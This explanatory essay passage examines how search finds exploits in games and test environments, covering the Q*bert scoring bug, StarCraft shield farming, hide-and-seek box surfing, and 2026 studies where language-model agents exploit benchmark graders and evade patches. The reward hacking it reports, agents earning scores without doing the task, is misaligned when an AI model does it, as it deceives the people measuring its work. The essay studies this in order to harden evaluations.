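Their search adjusts a single neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. In each iteration, the program makes 798 copies with small random changes and lets each copy play one game. It then averages the 50 best copies, giving the better ones more weight, and starts again from the result. The team trained three networks per game this way and three with a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI. Each trained network then played 30 games, which began with a short random wait so that no two were quite alike.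 The average scores on Q\*bert were:

| Search | Training time on 800 processors | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| Simple evolution strategy | 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

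The scores showed no sign of a bug after an hour, but after five hours one of the six networks had found one. It completed the first level and then jumped around, apparently at random. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, the cubes started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best by a learning program was around 24,000. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The scoring seems to have ended only because the run reached its time limit of 100,000 frames.

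The team could easily have missed the bug. If each five-hour run of the simple strategy has a one in three chance of finding it, three runs will all miss it about 30% of the time. That one in three is a very rough estimate based on one success in three runs, and the true chance of finding the bug could be much lower. Even the successful network scored low in 22 of its 30 games, so anyone who watched it play once would probably have seen nothing odd.

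The simple search strategy that found the bug wasn't stronger overall than OpenAI's. After five hours, it did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons across the eight games and significantly worse in 7. A developer choosing between the two by average results would have had little reason to prefer the one that found the bug.

The simple strategy also found a second exploit, in which the agent waits for an enemy to come close, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows it and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points for a new one. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game doesn't count the agent's death at all, and that this bug was already known. The agents could learn the trick because the team let each training game continue after a death.

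### What human players had seen

The Q\*bert bug is often described as one that decades of human play had missed, and BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found it. The article quoted Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, saying the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", though he didn't know the Atari version's code.

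Players soon complicated that account in the forum thread *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018). One player, FujiSkunk, was certain he had triggered the same bug many times. He would pull on the joystick during the end-of-level bonus so that he could move as soon as the next level began, and sometimes he fell off the pyramid instead. He never managed it consistently, and he didn't notice that he was gaining points. He was writing from memory, so he may have misidentified the bug.

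If he was right, players had already run into the flaw, but nobody had turned it into an exploit. The search could do that because it compared scores across thousands of games and kept whatever raised them, while a player who dies unexpectedly just starts again.

Another player suspected that the fault lay in the emulator, the software that imitates the console on a modern computer. By the end of March, a player called gsampson35 said he had reproduced the bug on his own console. He followed the program's route, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved along the bottom two rows. If he did reproduce it, the flaw is in the game, and a person can use it once shown how.

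### Later finds in games

The Q\*bert result is more than eight years old, and agents have found many more exploits in games since then. *AI Finds A Way* describes a case where patching one exploit led to another. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Its designers rewarded damage to enemies' health or shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies. After the designers patched this exploit, the agents broke the simulator itself. The first exploit was a flaw in the reward, and it may have yielded so much reward that the agents had no reason to explore the behavior they found next.

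In another case, Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. The agent stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new screens. Whidden fixed this with one change, raising the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

### How much search it took to reach box surfing

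In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, the seekers began to surf on boxes only after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. A search in which the hiders never learn this defence is therefore unlikely to expose the flaw that makes surfing possible. Baker and colleagues measured how much training the hiders needed to learn it.

The default set-up updated the policy from batches of 64,000 snippets of play, each ten time steps long. The agents learned ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. They learned surfing after about 380 million episodes, which would take roughly four days at the same speed. With batches of 32,000, they needed slightly more play to reach ramp defence. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged.

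This makes it risky to predict what a large search will find from the results of a small one. Halving the batch made little difference, but a team that halved it again would have had no sign that a flaw remained. That team could have truthfully reported that its agents found no way to abuse the boxes, even though OpenAI's agents surfed on them in the same game.

Other changes to the training had a similar effect. During training, a second network estimates how much reward to expect, and the program uses that estimate to judge which actions worked. By default, this network receives the position of everything on the map. When the researchers limited it to what each agent could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past the stage where seekers use ramps, even though the agents had the same abilities and information as before while playing.

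The training environment matters too, and surfing never appeared on the less varied maps without walls. In another version of the game, hiders earned reward for eating food that reappeared at random points in a central square. When the square's sides were a sixth of the width of the play area, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 15 billion samples. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion, and at a quarter, they settled for a small fort and ignored the food. Building the large fort was legitimate play, but an exploit that takes as much cooperation could also disappear from the results after a small change to the map.

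### Repaired environments, searched again

Several 2026 studies repaired an environment after agents had exploited it, then attacked it again. The agents are language models that operate a computer, and each environment is a set of tasks with a grader, a program that scores the result. An exploit here is a way to earn the score without doing the task.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used sets of tasks, including web browsing and desktop work. One agent looked for exploits and another repaired whatever the first one found. Before any repair, the exploits worked on nearly every task in nine of the ten sets. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits failed, so a developer who only replayed them would have thought nearly all ten sets were fixed. But when the researchers ran the search again, the share of exploitable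 tasks had fallen by more than half in only four sets.

The team continued with those four sets for three rounds. The share of exploitable tasks fell each time, ending below 10% in all four and at zero in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between these four sets and the other six to their original designs. The four kept the agent's work well separated from the grader, while some of the others ran both in the same process, which a patch to the code couldn't undo. The three rounds covered only sets that had already responded to repair, so the results don't show what three rounds would have done for the other six. The same kind of agent searched in every round, so zero means that this agent found no more exploits.

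A second project made its repairs with a weaker model, then tested them against stronger ones. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports that frontier models could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%, without seeing the grader's code. The researchers alternated attacks and repairs until the attacker found nothing or the budget ran out. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, 61% of Claude Opus 4.7's attacks succeeded before the repairs and none did afterwards.

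This is the best evidence that a repair can hold against a stronger search than the one that prompted it. The weaker attacker may have made up for its lack of skill with better information. That would fit the results on another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench, where access to the grader's code did the most to block attacks in which the attacker received hints. A studio could try something similar by letting its testing agents read the engine's collision shapes and contact forces as well as the score. However, a measured success rate of zero is less reliable when there were few attempts. If 100 attacks all fail, the true rate could still be about 3%.

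The third study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), ran one search for longer. Language models trained in simulated systems of rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while a program added constraints to close the loopholes they found. The researchers extended training from 10 iterations to 100 in five of these environments. In most of them the best score came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many later outputs scored poorly and reused the mechanism of an earlier exploit in a form that looked more compliant with the patch. The researchers attribute this to the many constraints that blocked the visible form of the rewarded exploit but not its mechanism.

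The result also casts doubt on the common practice of ending a search when the score stops improving, as the training runs in *NHL 26* did. In these environments, doing so would have ended the search while it was still finding loopholes.

All three studies deal with graders and written rules, so they apply to physics engines only by analogy. Nobody seems to have published comparable round-by-round figures for a physics engine.

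### When more search makes an exploit less attractive

A stronger search can also make an engine look cleaner by finding better ways to do the intended task. A longer search may find a swimming stroke that beats the glitch a shorter search would have returned, even though the glitch still works. A good shot in *NHL 26* can hide a weaker exploit in the same way.

In the Atari experiments, most of the networks playing the submarine game Seaquest learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. Almost any exploit would have scored higher. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the best network scored many points quickly by opening a hole at one side and sending the ball through it. Reinforcement learning also finds this legitimate strategy, and a minor bug would be unlikely to score more. On Q\*bert, by contrast, better ordinary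 play was unlikely to raise the score from 24,000 points to the nearly one million that the exploit earned.

The argument works for exploits that replace the intended play, but some exploits add to it. For example, an integration error might give a swimmer 2% more speed. Early in a search, a change to the stroke might add 20%, so the error hardly affects which swimmers win. Once the strokes are so good that each new change adds only 1%, exploiting the error is the biggest improvement left. More search then makes the exploit more likely to appear.

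A weak search can also miss a flaw because its agents lack the skill to reach it. The Q\*bert network had to finish the first level before the cubes could start blinking, and the seekers had to learn to climb ramps before they could get onto a box.
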